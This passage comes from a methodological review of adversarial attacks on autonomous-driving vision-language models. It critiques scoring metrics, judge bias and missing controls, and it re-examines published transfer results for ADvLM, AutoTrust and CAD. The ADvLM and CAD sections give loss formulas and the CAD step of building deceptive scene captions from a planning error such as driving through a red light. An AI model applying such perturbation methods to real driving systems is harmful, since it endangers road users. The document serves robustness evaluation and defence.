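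The two groups also report different scores for the unattacked model. Zhang and colleagues give Dolphins 42.6 on clean images, 2.3 points less than Wang and colleagues do, but they used an expanded version of the benchmark. Their best transferred attack lowered the score by 3.1 points, which is not much more than the gap between the two clean scores, so clean and attacked answers have to come from the same set-up.

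### What an LLM judge rewards

The judge has the largest weight in the DriveLM score, and its scores depend heavily on its prompt. The usual DriveLM prompt gives the judge only the model's answer and the reference answer. Xie and colleagues instead gave GPT-3.5 a marking scheme, then added the question and a description of the object it asks about. In one published example, the same answer scored 86 with the marking scheme alone, 65 with the question added and 60 with the description as well.

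If a judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the measured damage from an attack doesn't change, because the error cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from another. A judge that compresses scores into a narrower range is a more serious problem. For example, if it turns a true quality of q into a score of 40 + 0.5q, every drop shrinks by half. Xie and colleagues found that without the extra information the scores were very similar to one another, so the usual DriveLM prompt may understate the damage from an attack.

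A detailed marking scheme can also give a fluent answer points for style, even if following that answer would take a car through a red light. In another example from the same study, simulated water splashes obscured the camera view of a scene with a red light and a cyclist ahead. DriveLM's answer mentioned neither and listed four cars instead. It still received 40 points out of 100, including 20 for clarity and grammar.

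The choice of judge can also bias the scores. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the false scene descriptions for their attack and to score the answers, and they also tested the attack on it. The scores may still be right, but GPT-4o may rate answers differently when they resemble its own writing. A judge from another developer would remove this doubt.

### Score drop and attack success rate

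The score drop is the simplest measure of damage:

score drop = score on clean images − score on perturbed images

Some studies report the drop in score in points and others as a share of the clean score, and either may be written with a percent sign. Zhang and colleagues write that their white-box attack lowered Dolphins' score by 9.64%, meaning points. Wang and colleagues report a drop of 22.75% for their black-box attack on the same model, meaning a share of the clean score. The two attacks did about equal damage, lowering the score by 9.6 and 10.2 points, or by 22.6% and 22.8% of the clean score.

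The attack success rate (ASR) counts cases instead of averaging points:

ASR = number of successful cases / number of cases tested

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which wrong answers count as successes. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong on clean images and 45 wrong on perturbed ones, because the attack spoiled 20 right answers and 5 wrong answers happened to become right. Counting every wrong answer as a success gives an ASR of 45%, but that includes 25 questions the model also got wrong on clean images. Subtracting the clean error rate leaves a net effect of 15 percentage points. Counting only the 70 questions the model first got right gives 20/70, or 29%.

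### Two transfer rates

Neither measure shows how much of an attack's strength survives the move to another model. For that, the tester divides the effect on the victim by the effect of a white-box attack. Let D(s→v) be the score drop on victim v from a perturbation made on substitute s. Two denominators are possible:

source-normalised transfer rate = D(s→v) / D(s→s)

target-normalised transfer rate = D(s→v) / D(v→v)

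Take two invented models. A is fragile and loses 40 points to a white-box attack, while B is sturdier and loses 10.

| Perturbation made on | Tested on | Score drop | Source-normalised rate | Target-normalised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40 | – | – |
| B | B | 10 | – | – |
| A | B | 8 | 8/40 = 20% | 8/10 = 80% |
| B | A | 12 | 12/10 = 120% | 12/40 = 30% |

A's perturbations transfer poorly and B's transfer extremely well under the source-normalised rate. The ranking is reversed under the target-normalised rate, because A's perturbations do 80% of the damage that full access to B would allow, while B's do less than a third of the damage that full access to A would allow.

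A manufacturer who wants to know how much protection comes from keeping a model secret needs the target-normalised rate, because it compares the damage done by an attacker without access to the model with the damage done by one with access. For model B, secrecy reduces the loss only from 10 points to 8. The source-normalised rate is useful to someone who has measured an attack on a public model and wants to know how much of its effect to expect on other models. Papers therefore have to state which denominator they use. This applies to the transfer matrix of Fernandez and colleagues, which looks different when recalculated with the other denominator.

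Both rates become unreliable when the white-box effect is small. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, white-box FGSM lowered DriveLM's score by only 0.5 points, while FGSM perturbations made on Dolphins lowered it by 4.8, going by the printed total. The target-normalised rate is therefore about 890%, or about 700% if the printed total is the misprint. The rate is this high mainly because the white-box attack worked so badly, which makes it a poor measure of transfer. The denominator should come from the strongest white-box attack available, at the same budget and on the same questions, and the drops in points should be reported with the rate.

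### Counting changed wording as success

Some studies avoid reference answers altogether and compare the victim's answers before and after the attack. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, who use general image-text encoders as substitutes, do this with word overlap, also called Jaccard similarity:

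overlap = number of different words in both answers / number of different words in either answer

An attack counts as successful if the overlap falls below 0.5. The method takes little compute and needs no judge, but it measures vocabulary, and the most dangerous changes to a driving answer can be very small. "The traffic light ahead is red" and "The traffic light ahead is green" share five of their seven distinct words. Their overlap is 0.71, so an attack that turned red into green would count as a failure. The measure also ignores word order. "The car ahead of the truck is braking" and "The truck ahead of the car is braking" have an overlap of 1.

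Scoring by word overlap can just as easily lead to the opposite error, where a harmless rewording counts as a successful attack. "You must stop at the junction" and "Come to a halt before the intersection" mean the same thing, but they share only "the" out of twelve distinct words. Their overlap is 0.08, which counts as a clear success for the attacker.

One of the successful attacks that Bin Jahlan and colleagues show has an overlap of 0.27. Before the attack, Dolphins described a car that moved forward and then stopped. Afterwards, it described a car driving forward. Leaving out the stop could matter a great deal to a driver, but readers can only see the omission by comparing the sentences, because a rephrased description could also have scored 0.27. The scene's caption describes the vehicle as waiting in traffic, which suggests that the original answer was not quite right either.

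Ordinary variation in wording is a serious problem when scoring long descriptions, because a model that picks its words partly at random can describe the same clean video in two different ways. Bin Jahlan and colleagues queried each model once with the clean video and once with the perturbed one, using the same prompt, and attributed the difference to the attack. Without a second clean answer, the tester doesn't know how often the overlap falls below 0.5 when there is no attack. An ASR measured this way is best read as the rate at which descriptions changed. It can't be converted into a rate of dangerous answers, because it is based only on word overlap.

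### Answering without the image

All of these measures work only if the victim's answers depend on the image. Xie and colleagues tested this with DriveBench, a benchmark of 1,261 questions about 200 frames from the DriveLM data. They asked twelve VLMs the same questions with clean images, with fifteen kinds of visual damage such as fog, darkness, motion blur and failed cameras, and with completely black images. The table gives the judge scores of the two driving models, with scores for damaged images averaged over all fifteen kinds of damage.

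| Task | DriveLM, clean | DriveLM, damaged | DriveLM, black | Dolphins, clean | Dolphins, damaged | Dolphins, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 16.9 | 16.0 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Prediction | 44.3 | 39.7 | 4.7 | 32.7 | 29.9 | 40.0 |
| Planning | 68.7 | 67.6 | 65.2 | 52.9 | 53.8 | 61.0 |
| Behaviour | 42.8 | 40.4 | 27.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 11.9 |

Dolphins scored higher with black images than with clean ones on all four tasks. This may be partly because it was trained on a different driving dataset and did poorly on DriveLM's questions, so the result doesn't show that it ignores the camera on its own benchmark. The DriveLM model, which was trained on this kind of data, relied on the image for prediction but hardly at all for planning. Its 40-point drop in prediction was measured on only 61 questions, and some of the drop may have come from unusable answers to black images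 rather than lost information about the scene.

Given these numbers, an attack that hid the whole scene from DriveLM might lower its score on planning questions by about 3.5 points. A three-point drop looks like robustness, but it could mean that the model used almost nothing from the camera. A much larger drop would mean that the perturbation had misled the model, which is worse than hiding the scene. Hiding the whole scene from Dolphins would raise its score.

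The models can answer without seeing the images because the questions contain many clues. They often name the camera and the position of an object, and Xie and colleagues found that a model could guess from this how the object was moving. Planning questions can be answered with advice that fits any street. In response to a question about which actions could cause a collision, GPT-4o warned against sudden acceleration and changing lanes, and the judge gave the answer 87 points.

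Lopsided data can also help a model keep its score under attack. In the original DriveLM data, "going straight" is the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own behaviour. A model that always gives this answer scores 78.6% both on clean images and under any attack, so its score drop is zero. DriveBench uses a more balanced selection, so the problem is probably worse in tests on the original data. *Are VLMs Ready* (Xie, 2025), the supplement to the DriveBench paper, reports that DriveLM reached over 90% accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions without any visual input.

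Accuracy scores can also distort comparisons between victim models. On DriveBench's multiple-choice perception questions, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and the largest Qwen2-VL model scored 60.0%. With black images, GPT-4o stayed at 59.5% and Qwen2-VL fell to 23.5%. A perturbation that damaged both models' view of the scene equally could therefore lower Qwen2-VL's score and leave GPT-4o's unchanged, and a tester who looked only at the scores would conclude that the attack had failed to transfer to GPT-4o.

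Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, built a benchmark of closed questions because they consider open-ended ones insufficient. Closed questions remove the need for a judge, but the multiple-choice results show that they don't prevent guessing. A better remedy for guessing is to ask every question with a black image as well, and to analyse separately the questions that the model gets right only with the real image. The tester should choose these questions on one set of runs and measure the clean score on another, because some of the chosen answers will have been right by luck and the score would drop on a second run even without an attack.

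### Controls for a sound test

The black image shows how much of the score an attack on the camera could affect. Other controls rule out alternative explanations for a drop in the score.

Repeated clean runs show how much the score varies without an attack, since language models often choose words partly at random and the judge may too. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report a spread for each result. On DriveLM, the ten rival attacks ended within 1.2 points of each other, with spreads of 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the ranking among most of them is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues give no spread for their question-answering results. When success means a changed answer, the tester should also compare pairs of clean runs by the same criterion and subtract the percentage that count as changed. If 30% of clean pairs count as changed and 46% of attacked pairs do, the attack accounts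 for only 16 percentage points.

Testers compare the attack with random noise of equal size to check whether any disturbance would have done the same damage. For a budget of 0.1, the tester moves every colour value up or down by 0.1 at random, then resizes and compresses the noisy image in the same way as the attacked one. The perturbation's contribution is the difference between the two drops in score. If the attack lowers the score by 6 points and the noise lowers it by 5, the perturbation computed on the substitute has contributed one point, and the result is mainly evidence that the victim is sensitive to noise. This control is especially important at the large budgets used in the driving studies. The tester can also apply a perturbation made for one scene to a different scene, which preserves the perturbation's texture as well as its size.

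Subtracting clean errors, as in the example with 100 questions, keeps the model's ordinary mistakes out of the attack's success rate. This matters more for driving VLMs than for good image classifiers because driving VLMs make many more mistakes. In DriveBench, GPT-4o correctly answered 25.5% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, while guessing among four options would give 25%. An attack can hardly lower accuracy that is already at chance level, so those questions are almost useless for measuring transfer.

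Human checks show whether the judge's verdicts mean what the tester thinks they mean. People who don't know which answers come from attacked images read a random sample and mark whether a driver would act differently. The tester can then correct for the judge's errors:

measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here h is the share of real changes that the judge detects, and f is the share of harmless changes that it wrongly reports. If h is 90%, f is 15% and the attack changes 10% of the answers, the judge will report changes in 22.5% of them, more than twice the true figure. The sample has to include attacked answers because a judge that is reliable on normal sentences may be less reliable on the odd ones an attacked model produces.

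Confidence intervals, finally, have to respect the way the data were collected. Neighbouring frames from one drive show the same street in the same light, and several questions often concern the same frame. If an attack works on one of them, it will probably work on the others, so a thousand questions contain less information than a thousand independent tests. A standard approximation divides the number of questions by

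1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per drive and ρ measures how similar the results within a drive are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 drives, 50 questions each and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, and 1,000 questions are worth about 170. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error grows from 3 points to between 7 and 8.

The same caution applies to datasets of attacked images. The 16,304 attacked image questions that Wang and colleagues published are 4,076 original questions, each attacked at four perturbation budgets. To get a realistic interval, the tester calculates the drop for each question, then repeatedly draws whole drives at random, with replacement. The spread of the average drop across these draws shows how much the result depends on which streets were in the test. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack three times on the same frames,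 which can't measure this dependence.

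## Experiments that transfer between two driving models

Researchers seem to have tested the transfer of whole-image perturbations in both directions between only one pair of driving VLMs, DriveLM and Dolphins. Zhang and colleagues did this first, in a 2024 preprint that appeared in *Machine Intelligence Research* in 2026. A team with several of the same members repeated the test in 2025 and got different results.

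### How ADvLM computes a perturbation

Zhang and colleagues' attack, ADvLM, extends PGD to handle differences in how people word the same question to a driving VLM and changes in the view as the car moves.

To cover different wordings, GPT-4V, a general VLM from OpenAI, writes paraphrases of each question. The attack keeps the ones with the lowest penalty:

penalty = semantic entropy + β · (1 − cosine similarity to the original question)

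Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning, and the cosine compares word vectors for the two questions. Zhang and colleagues say the penalty balances consistent meaning against varied wording. But with a positive β, the second term favours paraphrases whose vectors are close to the original's, so GPT-4V probably has to supply most of the variety.

To cover the changing view, the attack picks key frames from the clip using the model's attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives each part of the picture. It starts with the first frame, then repeatedly adds the frame whose map least resembles the average map of the frames already chosen. Zhang and colleagues used six key frames for Dolphins, which reads video, and one for DriveLM, which reads single images.

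The attack then minimises a combined loss:

loss = 0.6 · image loss + 0.4 · scene loss

The image loss and the scene loss are each the negative logarithm of the probability of an unwanted answer, summed over the paraphrases. The image loss uses frames with altered perspective, and the scene loss uses the key frames. The attack computes one perturbation for the whole clip in 50 steps, with a budget of 0.1.

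ADvLM uses a single substitute model, and no part of it deals with differences between models. It may still help transfer for the same reason random resizing does, because the perturbation has to work on many versions of the input.

The paraphrases added little on the standard questions. In a five-step attack on Dolphins, going from one wording to five lowered the score only from 33.99 to 32.88. For DriveLM, Zhang and colleagues report a fall from 57.14 to 50.00. They call these final scores, but 57.14 is higher than DriveLM's final score on clean images, so the numbers are probably accuracies. The paraphrases help mainly when the tester rewords the questions.

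### The scores

Zhang and colleagues describe their transfer test inconsistently. They name Dolphins as the victim and DriveLM as the substitute, then say that they used Dolphins to generate the perturbations and DriveLM as the target. The captions of the results tables, which list both the model under test and the model the perturbation came from, show that they ran the test in both directions.

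The description is also unclear about which images they used to compute the perturbations. It mentions the Dolphins dataset for generating the attack on DriveLM. If they computed perturbations on Dolphins videos and added them to DriveLM images, the perturbations had to transfer to new scenes as well as a new model, which is a harder test.

The table gives final scores under a white-box attack and under a perturbation transferred from the other driving model. The last column is the target-normalised transfer rate.

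| Victim and clean score | Attack | White-box score | Transferred score | White-box drop | Transferred drop | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, 56.55 | ADvLM | 39.58 | 49.06 | 16.97 | 7.49 | 44% |
| DriveLM, 56.55 | PGD | 42.49 | 52.10 | 14.06 | 4.45 | 32% |
| DriveLM, 56.55 | FGSM | 56.01 | 51.74 | 0.54 | 4.81 | – |
| Dolphins, 42.63 | ADvLM | 32.99 | 39.54 | 9.64 | 3.09 | 32% |
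| Dolphins, 42.63 | PGD | 33.60 | 40.53 | 9.03 | 2.10 | 23% |
| Dolphins, 42.63 | FGSM | 43.61 | 41.16 | −0.98 | 1.47 | – |

Between a quarter and a half of the damage therefore carried over to the other model. ADvLM transferred better than PGD in both directions, but on Dolphins its lead was only one point. The run-to-run spread on Dolphins in the 2025 test was also about one point, so this lead could be due to chance.

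The source-normalised rates would be 78% from Dolphins to DriveLM and 18% from DriveLM to Dolphins, but they mean little because they divide points on one benchmark by points on another.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ADvLM with AttackVLM and AnyAttack, two attacks on general VLMs. Each of these two attacks has the same scores in the white-box and transfer results, down to the last decimal of every part. Both are black-box methods, so Zhang and colleagues probably ran each one once and printed the result twice. ADvLM's large white-box lead therefore comes from a comparison in which it had access to the victim model and the other two did not. In the transfer comparison, which is fairer, AttackVLM lowered DriveLM's score by 2.5 points and AnyAttack lowered it by 1.9, while neither lowered Dolphins' score by as much as one point.

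### Which parts of the score fell

With the usual weights, the 7.49-point drop on DriveLM splits up as follows.

| Part of the score | Clean | White-box ADvLM | Transferred ADvLM | Points of the 7.49 | Transferred drop as share of white-box drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT judge | 66.60 | 43.73 | 56.24 | 4.14 | 45% |
| Match | 31.73 | 24.86 | 23.91 | 1.56 | 114% |
| Accuracy | 71.43 | 52.38 | 66.25 | 1.04 | 27% |
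| Language | 46.39 | 33.19 | 42.64 | 0.75 | 28% |

More than half of the drop comes from the ChatGPT judge, so the result depends heavily on how reliable that judge is.

Match is the only part where the transferred attack did as much damage as the white-box one. It also transferred best under PGD, where the transferred attack caused 70% of the white-box drop in match, compared with 21% to 30% for the other parts. One plausible reason is that locating objects depends heavily on the vision encoder, which a transferred perturbation can disturb even if it was made without access to the victim's language model. Answering multiple-choice questions correctly may depend more on the language model. This is only a hypothesis, because match was low even on clean images.

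DriveLM's accuracies on clean images and under the white-box FGSM, PGD and ADvLM attacks all fit a test with 42 fixed-answer questions. For example, 71.43% is 30 out of 42 and 52.38% is 22 out of 42. None of the accuracies under the three transferred attacks fits such a test, since 66.25%, for instance, would be about 27.8 correct answers. Zhang and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used different questions for the transfer test. If they used different questions, the clean score they reuse is the wrong baseline.

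On Dolphins, the scene and weather tasks account for about two thirds of the total drop in score across the six tasks after transfer. The scene score fell by 7.1 points and the weather score by 4.9. The open task's score fell by 12.4 points under the white-box attack but by only 1.1 after transfer.

The result on Dolphins may also depend on a single setting. Zhang and colleagues tested different numbers of key frames and report that the attack worked best with six, giving a score of 39.54, against 42.31 with four and 41.67 with eight. The 39.54 matches the transferred score rather than the white-box score of 32.99, which suggests that this comparison was a transfer test. If so, the attack lowered Dolphins' score by 3.1 points with six frames, 1.0 with eight and 0.3 with four. Zhang and colleagues would then have chosen the setting that happened to work best on the test data, and the drop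 would probably be smaller on new videos.

### Why transferred FGSM did more damage than white-box FGSM

With FGSM, perturbations transferred from the other model worked better than white-box ones on both models, and on Dolphins the white-box attack raised the score. This is unexpected, because an attacker with the victim's own gradient should do at least as well as one using another model's.

White-box FGSM was probably so weak because it takes a single large step. PGD, with the same access and budget, took many small steps and lowered DriveLM's score by 14 points.

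The parts of the score suggest a possible reason why the gradient from Dolphins worked better than DriveLM's own. White-box FGSM lowered DriveLM's language score by 7.0 points and slightly raised the other three parts. Transferred FGSM left the language score almost unchanged but lowered the judge score by 6.3 points and the match score by 4.4. The loss depends on the exact words of an answer, so a step along DriveLM's own gradient may mostly have changed its phrasing. A step computed on Dolphins isn't fitted to DriveLM's phrasing and may instead have disrupted how it perceived the scene.

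The transferred step may also have acted as little more than noise, since Zhang and colleagues report no random-noise control to rule this out. The white-box FGSM attack changed the pixels by just as much and did almost no harm, which is some evidence against this explanation.

### The 2025 re-run

Wang and colleagues reran ADvLM, PGD and FGSM as baselines for their own attack. As before, they computed the perturbations on one driving model and tested them on the other.

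| Victim | Attack | Drop in the 2024 test | Drop in the 2025 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | ADvLM | 7.49 | 4.22 |
| DriveLM | PGD | 4.45 | 4.32 |
| DriveLM | FGSM | 4.81 | 3.78 |
| Dolphins | ADvLM | 3.09 | 6.35 |
| Dolphins | PGD | 2.10 | 3.39 |
| Dolphins | FGSM | 1.47 | 0.34 |

In 2024, ADvLM lowered DriveLM's score by more than twice as much as Dolphins' score. In the re-run, it lowered Dolphins' score more. As a share of the clean scores, the drops were 13% on DriveLM and 7% on Dolphins in 2024, and 8% on DriveLM and 14% on Dolphins in the re-run.

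The two tests differ in several ways:

| | 2024 test | 2025 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLM score | weighted total of four parts | plain average of five parts |
| Questions | expanded versions of both benchmarks | DriveLM-nuScenes and the Dolphins benchmark |
| Steps | 50 | 160 |
| Budget | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Runs per result | not stated | three |

The scoring formula doesn't explain the difference. With the 2024 weights, ADvLM's drop on DriveLM in the re-run is 3.6 points, even further from 7.49. Compared with 2024, the judge score fell by less (3.4 points instead of 10.4) and the match score fell by more (11.3 points).

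A general change in the victims is also an unlikely explanation. The PGD result on DriveLM was nearly the same in both tests, and so was the FGSM result if the printed total from 2024 is a misprint and the true drop was 3.8. FGSM and PGD also still lowered DriveLM's score more than Dolphins'. Only ADvLM switched which model it damaged more, so the most likely cause is something specific to how the team ran that attack, such as the choice of paraphrases or key frames. The larger number of steps could have fitted the perturbation too closely to the substitute, but that would not explain why the damage to Dolphins doubled.

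Chance may also have contributed. The two ADvLM drops in the re-run differ by 2.1 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.7 if the published spreads are standard deviations of independent results. The 2024 test has no published spread. Together, the two tests are good evidence that transferred perturbations lower scores on both models, but they don't establish which model is more vulnerable.

The re-run also weakens the case for ADvLM as a transfer method. ADvLM beat PGD by three points on Dolphins but did no better than PGD on DriveLM. The ten existing attacks scored close together on DriveLM even though their methods differ, with some working by querying the victim model. One would expect such similar scores if DriveLM reacted mainly to the amount of noise in the image.

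No independent team seems to have repeated the ADvLM experiment. Bin Jahlan and colleagues quote its drops of 7.49 and 3.09 in their October 2026 study but did not run the attack again. They list both drops under Dolphins, although the 7.49 figure is for DriveLM. Fernandez and colleagues independently tested transfer between driving models, but they used printed patches.

### From DriveLM to general models

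Zhang and colleagues also tried perturbations from DriveLM on four general VLMs, using the DriveLM questions. The table gives the drop in final score.

| Victim | Clean score | FGSM | PGD | ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 48.77 | 6.59 | 10.95 | 17.94 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46.23 | 5.11 | 10.76 | 15.71 |
| GPT-4V | 49.89 | 5.26 | 10.35 | 14.76 |
| MMGPT | 45.58 | 1.75 | 4.30 | 8.15 |

These drops are surprisingly large. ADvLM's perturbations lowered LLaVA's score by more points than DriveLM's, even though Zhang and colleagues had computed them on DriveLM. They also lowered the scores of all four general models by far more than the 3.09 points Dolphins lost, though that figure comes from a different benchmark. AttackVLM and AnyAttack lowered the general models' scores by similar amounts. AttackVLM had a slightly larger effect than ADvLM on MiniGPT-4, as did AnyAttack on GPT-4V.

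The re-run did not reproduce this. When Wang and colleagues tested ADvLM on general models with the Dolphins benchmark, LLaVA's score fell from 45.50 to 44.97 and MiniGPT-4's from 30.21 to 30.05, both well within the run-to-run spread. InstructBLIP lost 5.4 points and GPT-4o lost 2.1. Different questions may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results, and Wang and colleagues may also have used a different substitute or other versions of the models. But a 17.9-point drop in one test and a 0.5-point drop in the other, on models both called LLaVA, is too large a difference to ignore. The 2024 figures for general models need an independent repeat before anyone relies on them.

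### The transfer test in AutoTrust

*AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how trustworthy driving VLMs are, includes a transfer test that used a general model as the substitute, so it does not test transfer between two driving models. However, it attacks more driving models than the ADvLM study and comes from a separate team.

The researchers used 100 steps of PGD to compute perturbations on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The budget was 16 brightness levels, or about 0.063, so the perturbations were smaller than in the ADvLM tests. The attack treated each question as a choice between candidate answers, and the researchers measured accuracy on closed questions.

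The victim models included both variants of DriveLM, which Hua and colleagues trained themselves. The other driving models were Dolphins and EM-VLM4AD, a small model with 738 million parameters. The table gives unweighted averages over five question sets, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD | Transferred drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
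| DriveLM (BLIP-2) | 53.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.1 |
| DriveLM (LLaMA-Adapter V2) | 45.4 | 13.5 | 44.8 | 0.6 |
| Dolphins | 52.7 | 2.6 | 50.8 | 1.9 |
| EM-VLM4AD | 35.0 | 25.0 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 63.9 | 0.8 | 61.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.4 | – | 62.5 | 3.9 |

White-box attacks severely degraded most of these models, but less than 4% of the damage transferred to any of the driving models. The white-box attack used only ten steps, so the two columns don't come from exactly the same attack. A longer white-box attack would probably have made the share that transferred smaller.

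Hua and colleagues conclude that larger models such as GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-v1.6 resist transferred attacks better. These two had the highest average accuracy under attack, but they also had the highest accuracy on clean images, and on average they lost more accuracy than any of the driving models. Size is also a doubtful explanation because Dolphins has more parameters (9 billion) than LLaVA-v1.6 (7.6 billion).

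Some of the small drops in accuracy are not signs of robustness. On the NuScenes-MQA question set, the two DriveLM variants and EM-VLM4AD scored between 48.2% and 48.6%, and the transferred attack did not change any of their scores. EM-VLM4AD's accuracy on this set did not fall even under the white-box attack, probably because the model made little use of the picture when answering.

These results differ from the drops of 4 to 7 points that ADvLM caused on DriveLM, partly because the studies used different measures. The smaller budget and the general substitute may also explain part of the difference. The studies are much closer on accuracy alone. In the 2024 test, transferred FGSM and PGD each lowered DriveLM's accuracy by about 2 points and ADvLM lowered it by 5. In the re-run, none of the three attacks lowered it. In AutoTrust, accuracy on DriveLM-style questions rose by 0.8 points for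 the BLIP-2 variant and fell by 2.8 for the other. Most of the damage in the ADvLM tests was to judged answers and object locations, which AutoTrust's transfer test did not measure.

The clearest exception is Dolphins on NuScenes-QA, where accuracy fell from 42.5% to 35.5%, a drop about 18% as large as the white-box one. NuScenes-QA has 7,068 questions from 5,285 scenes, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Hua and colleagues describe Dolphins as significantly vulnerable on the DriveLM questions, but its accuracy there rose from 27.7% on clean images to 28.7% under attack.

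## Experiments with a general image-text encoder as substitute

ADvLM and AutoTrust both computed their perturbations with a complete VLM. An attacker can also use only a public vision encoder such as CLIP. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes vision encoders as standardised and often shared between VLMs. A perturbation that moves an image's vector far enough in a public encoder may therefore also mislead a driving model that the attacker has never seen.

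When an attack targets only the encoder, the gradient doesn't have to pass through a language model with billions of parameters. The attack also involves no prompt, which removes one source of overfitting. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models* that existing attacks easily overfit to a certain model or prompt. An attack on the encoder can still overfit to that encoder, though. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), how well such attacks transfer between VLMs with different architectures remains poorly understood.

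### The three losses of CAD

Wang and colleagues built an attack of this kind for driving, called Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD), with CLIP as the substitute. CAD first gives GPT-4o the frames and a planning error, such as driving on at a red light. GPT-4o then works backwards, proposing a wrong prediction that would explain the error (the crossing traffic will stop) and a wrong perception that would explain the prediction (the light is green). CAD joins these pieces into one deceptive caption of the scene.

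Let V(x + δ) be CLIP's vector for the perturbed image, W(text) its vector for a piece of text, and cos the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The attack minimises three losses together:

caption loss = 1 − cos( V(x + δ), W(deceptive caption) )

safety loss = cos( V(x + δ), W(clean judgement) ) − cos( V(x + δ), W(opposite judgement) )

distance loss = cos( V(x + δ), V(x) )

The caption loss pulls the image towards the false story. For the safety loss, the attack first uses CLIP to find which description fits the clean image better, "A safe driving scenario" or "An unsafe driving scenario", and then pushes the image towards the other one. Wang and colleagues write this loss with probabilities and logarithms, but with only two descriptions it reduces to the difference shown here, apart from a constant factor. The distance loss pushes the image's vector away from its original position in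 any direction.

The safety loss can make a dangerous scene look safe, which might cause a collision, or a safe scene look dangerous, which might only cause needless braking. The driving scores do not distinguish between these outcomes.

The total loss is

0.75 · caption loss + 0.05 · safety loss + 0.75 · distance loss

Removing the safety loss weakened the attack by 14% on average, despite its small weight of 0.05, compared with 20% for the caption loss and 15% for the distance loss. The code may multiply the similarities by a large constant before turning them into probabilities, as CLIP normally does, but the published formula omits this constant. Anyone repeating the attack would need to check this, because it determines how much the safety loss counts.

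Wang and colleagues chose the weights using trial runs scored on Dolphins. CAD sends no queries to the victim when it computes a perturbation, but its settings were tuned with feedback from Dolphins. The results on other models are therefore cleaner tests of transfer.

### How far the scores fell

In the open-loop tests, CAD did more damage to all six models than any of the ten other attacks. The table gives final scores with their spread over three runs. The general models answered the Dolphins questions. The last two columns show the other attacks' results at the same budget of 0.1, with AnyAttack listed separately because it was the strongest of them on every model.

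| Victim | Clean score | Score under CAD | Drop | Share of clean score | Drop under AnyAttack | Drop under the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 44.88 ± 0.97 | 34.67 ± 0.98 | 10.2 | 23% | 6.5 | 0.3 to 6.4 |
| DriveLM | 53.55 ± 0.72 | 46.32 ± 0.60 | 7.2 | 14% | 4.9 | 3.8 to 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.61 ± 1.80 | 33.90 ± 1.30 | 13.7 | 29% | 8.0 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 41.69 ± 1.60 | 32.34 ± 1.03 | 9.4 | 22% | 8.2 | 4.4 to 5.8 |
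| LLaVA | 45.50 ± 1.45 | 36.90 ± 1.20 | 8.6 | 19% | 6.4 | −0.4 to 0.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.21 ± 1.12 | 26.82 ± 1.05 | 3.4 | 11% | 1.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

These drops are all larger than the run-to-run spread. Wang and colleagues did not test random noise, but the weaker competing attacks can partly substitute for it. On InstructBLIP, nine different attacks each lowered the score by about five points, so any perturbation of this size might do the same, and perhaps only half of CAD's effect comes from what it computed on CLIP. DriveLM shows a similar pattern. But on LLaVA and GPT-4o, the nine competing attacks had little or no effect, so noise probably doesn't explain the 8.6 and 13.7 points these models lost under CAD.

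GPT-4o suffered the largest drop, even though nothing is publicly known about its encoder. However, GPT-4o also wrote the deceptive captions and judged the answers, so this result most needs repeating with a different judge. The model-by-model comparison in the paper's text also wrongly gives LLaVA's loss as 13.5%, which is DriveLM's figure. LLaVA lost 18.9% and was not especially robust.

On Dolphins, CAD lowered all six task scores. Weather fell by 14.4 points, the object task by 13.6, and the other four by 7.5 to 10.2. The drop in every task makes this result more convincing than FGSM's on the same model, where a large rise in one task hid falls in others.

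### What the DriveLM result implies

The drop on DriveLM is much less even. Each part below has a weight of one fifth.

| Part of the DriveLM score | Clean | Under CAD | Contribution to the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 38.31 | 19.58 | 3.75 |
| GPT judge, on answers otherwise scored by wording | 41.54 | 32.31 | 1.85 |
| Language | 48.16 | 40.86 | 1.46 |
| ChatGPT judge | 69.77 | 68.87 | 0.18 |
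| Accuracy | 70.00 | 70.00 | 0.00 |

Match accounts for just over half of the drop, and the GPT judge's score and the language score account for nearly all the rest. Both of these scores are computed from the same answers, the ones scored on wording, so the formula counts any damage to those answers twice. The GPT judge's score fell along with the language score, which suggests that the answers lost content as well as their usual phrasing.

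CAD therefore made DriveLM worse at locating and describing things. There is little sign that these errors spread to its decisions, although CAD builds its caption backwards from a planning error to make that happen. Accuracy did not change, and the original ChatGPT judge score fell by only 0.9 points, a smaller drop than eight of the ten rival attacks caused.

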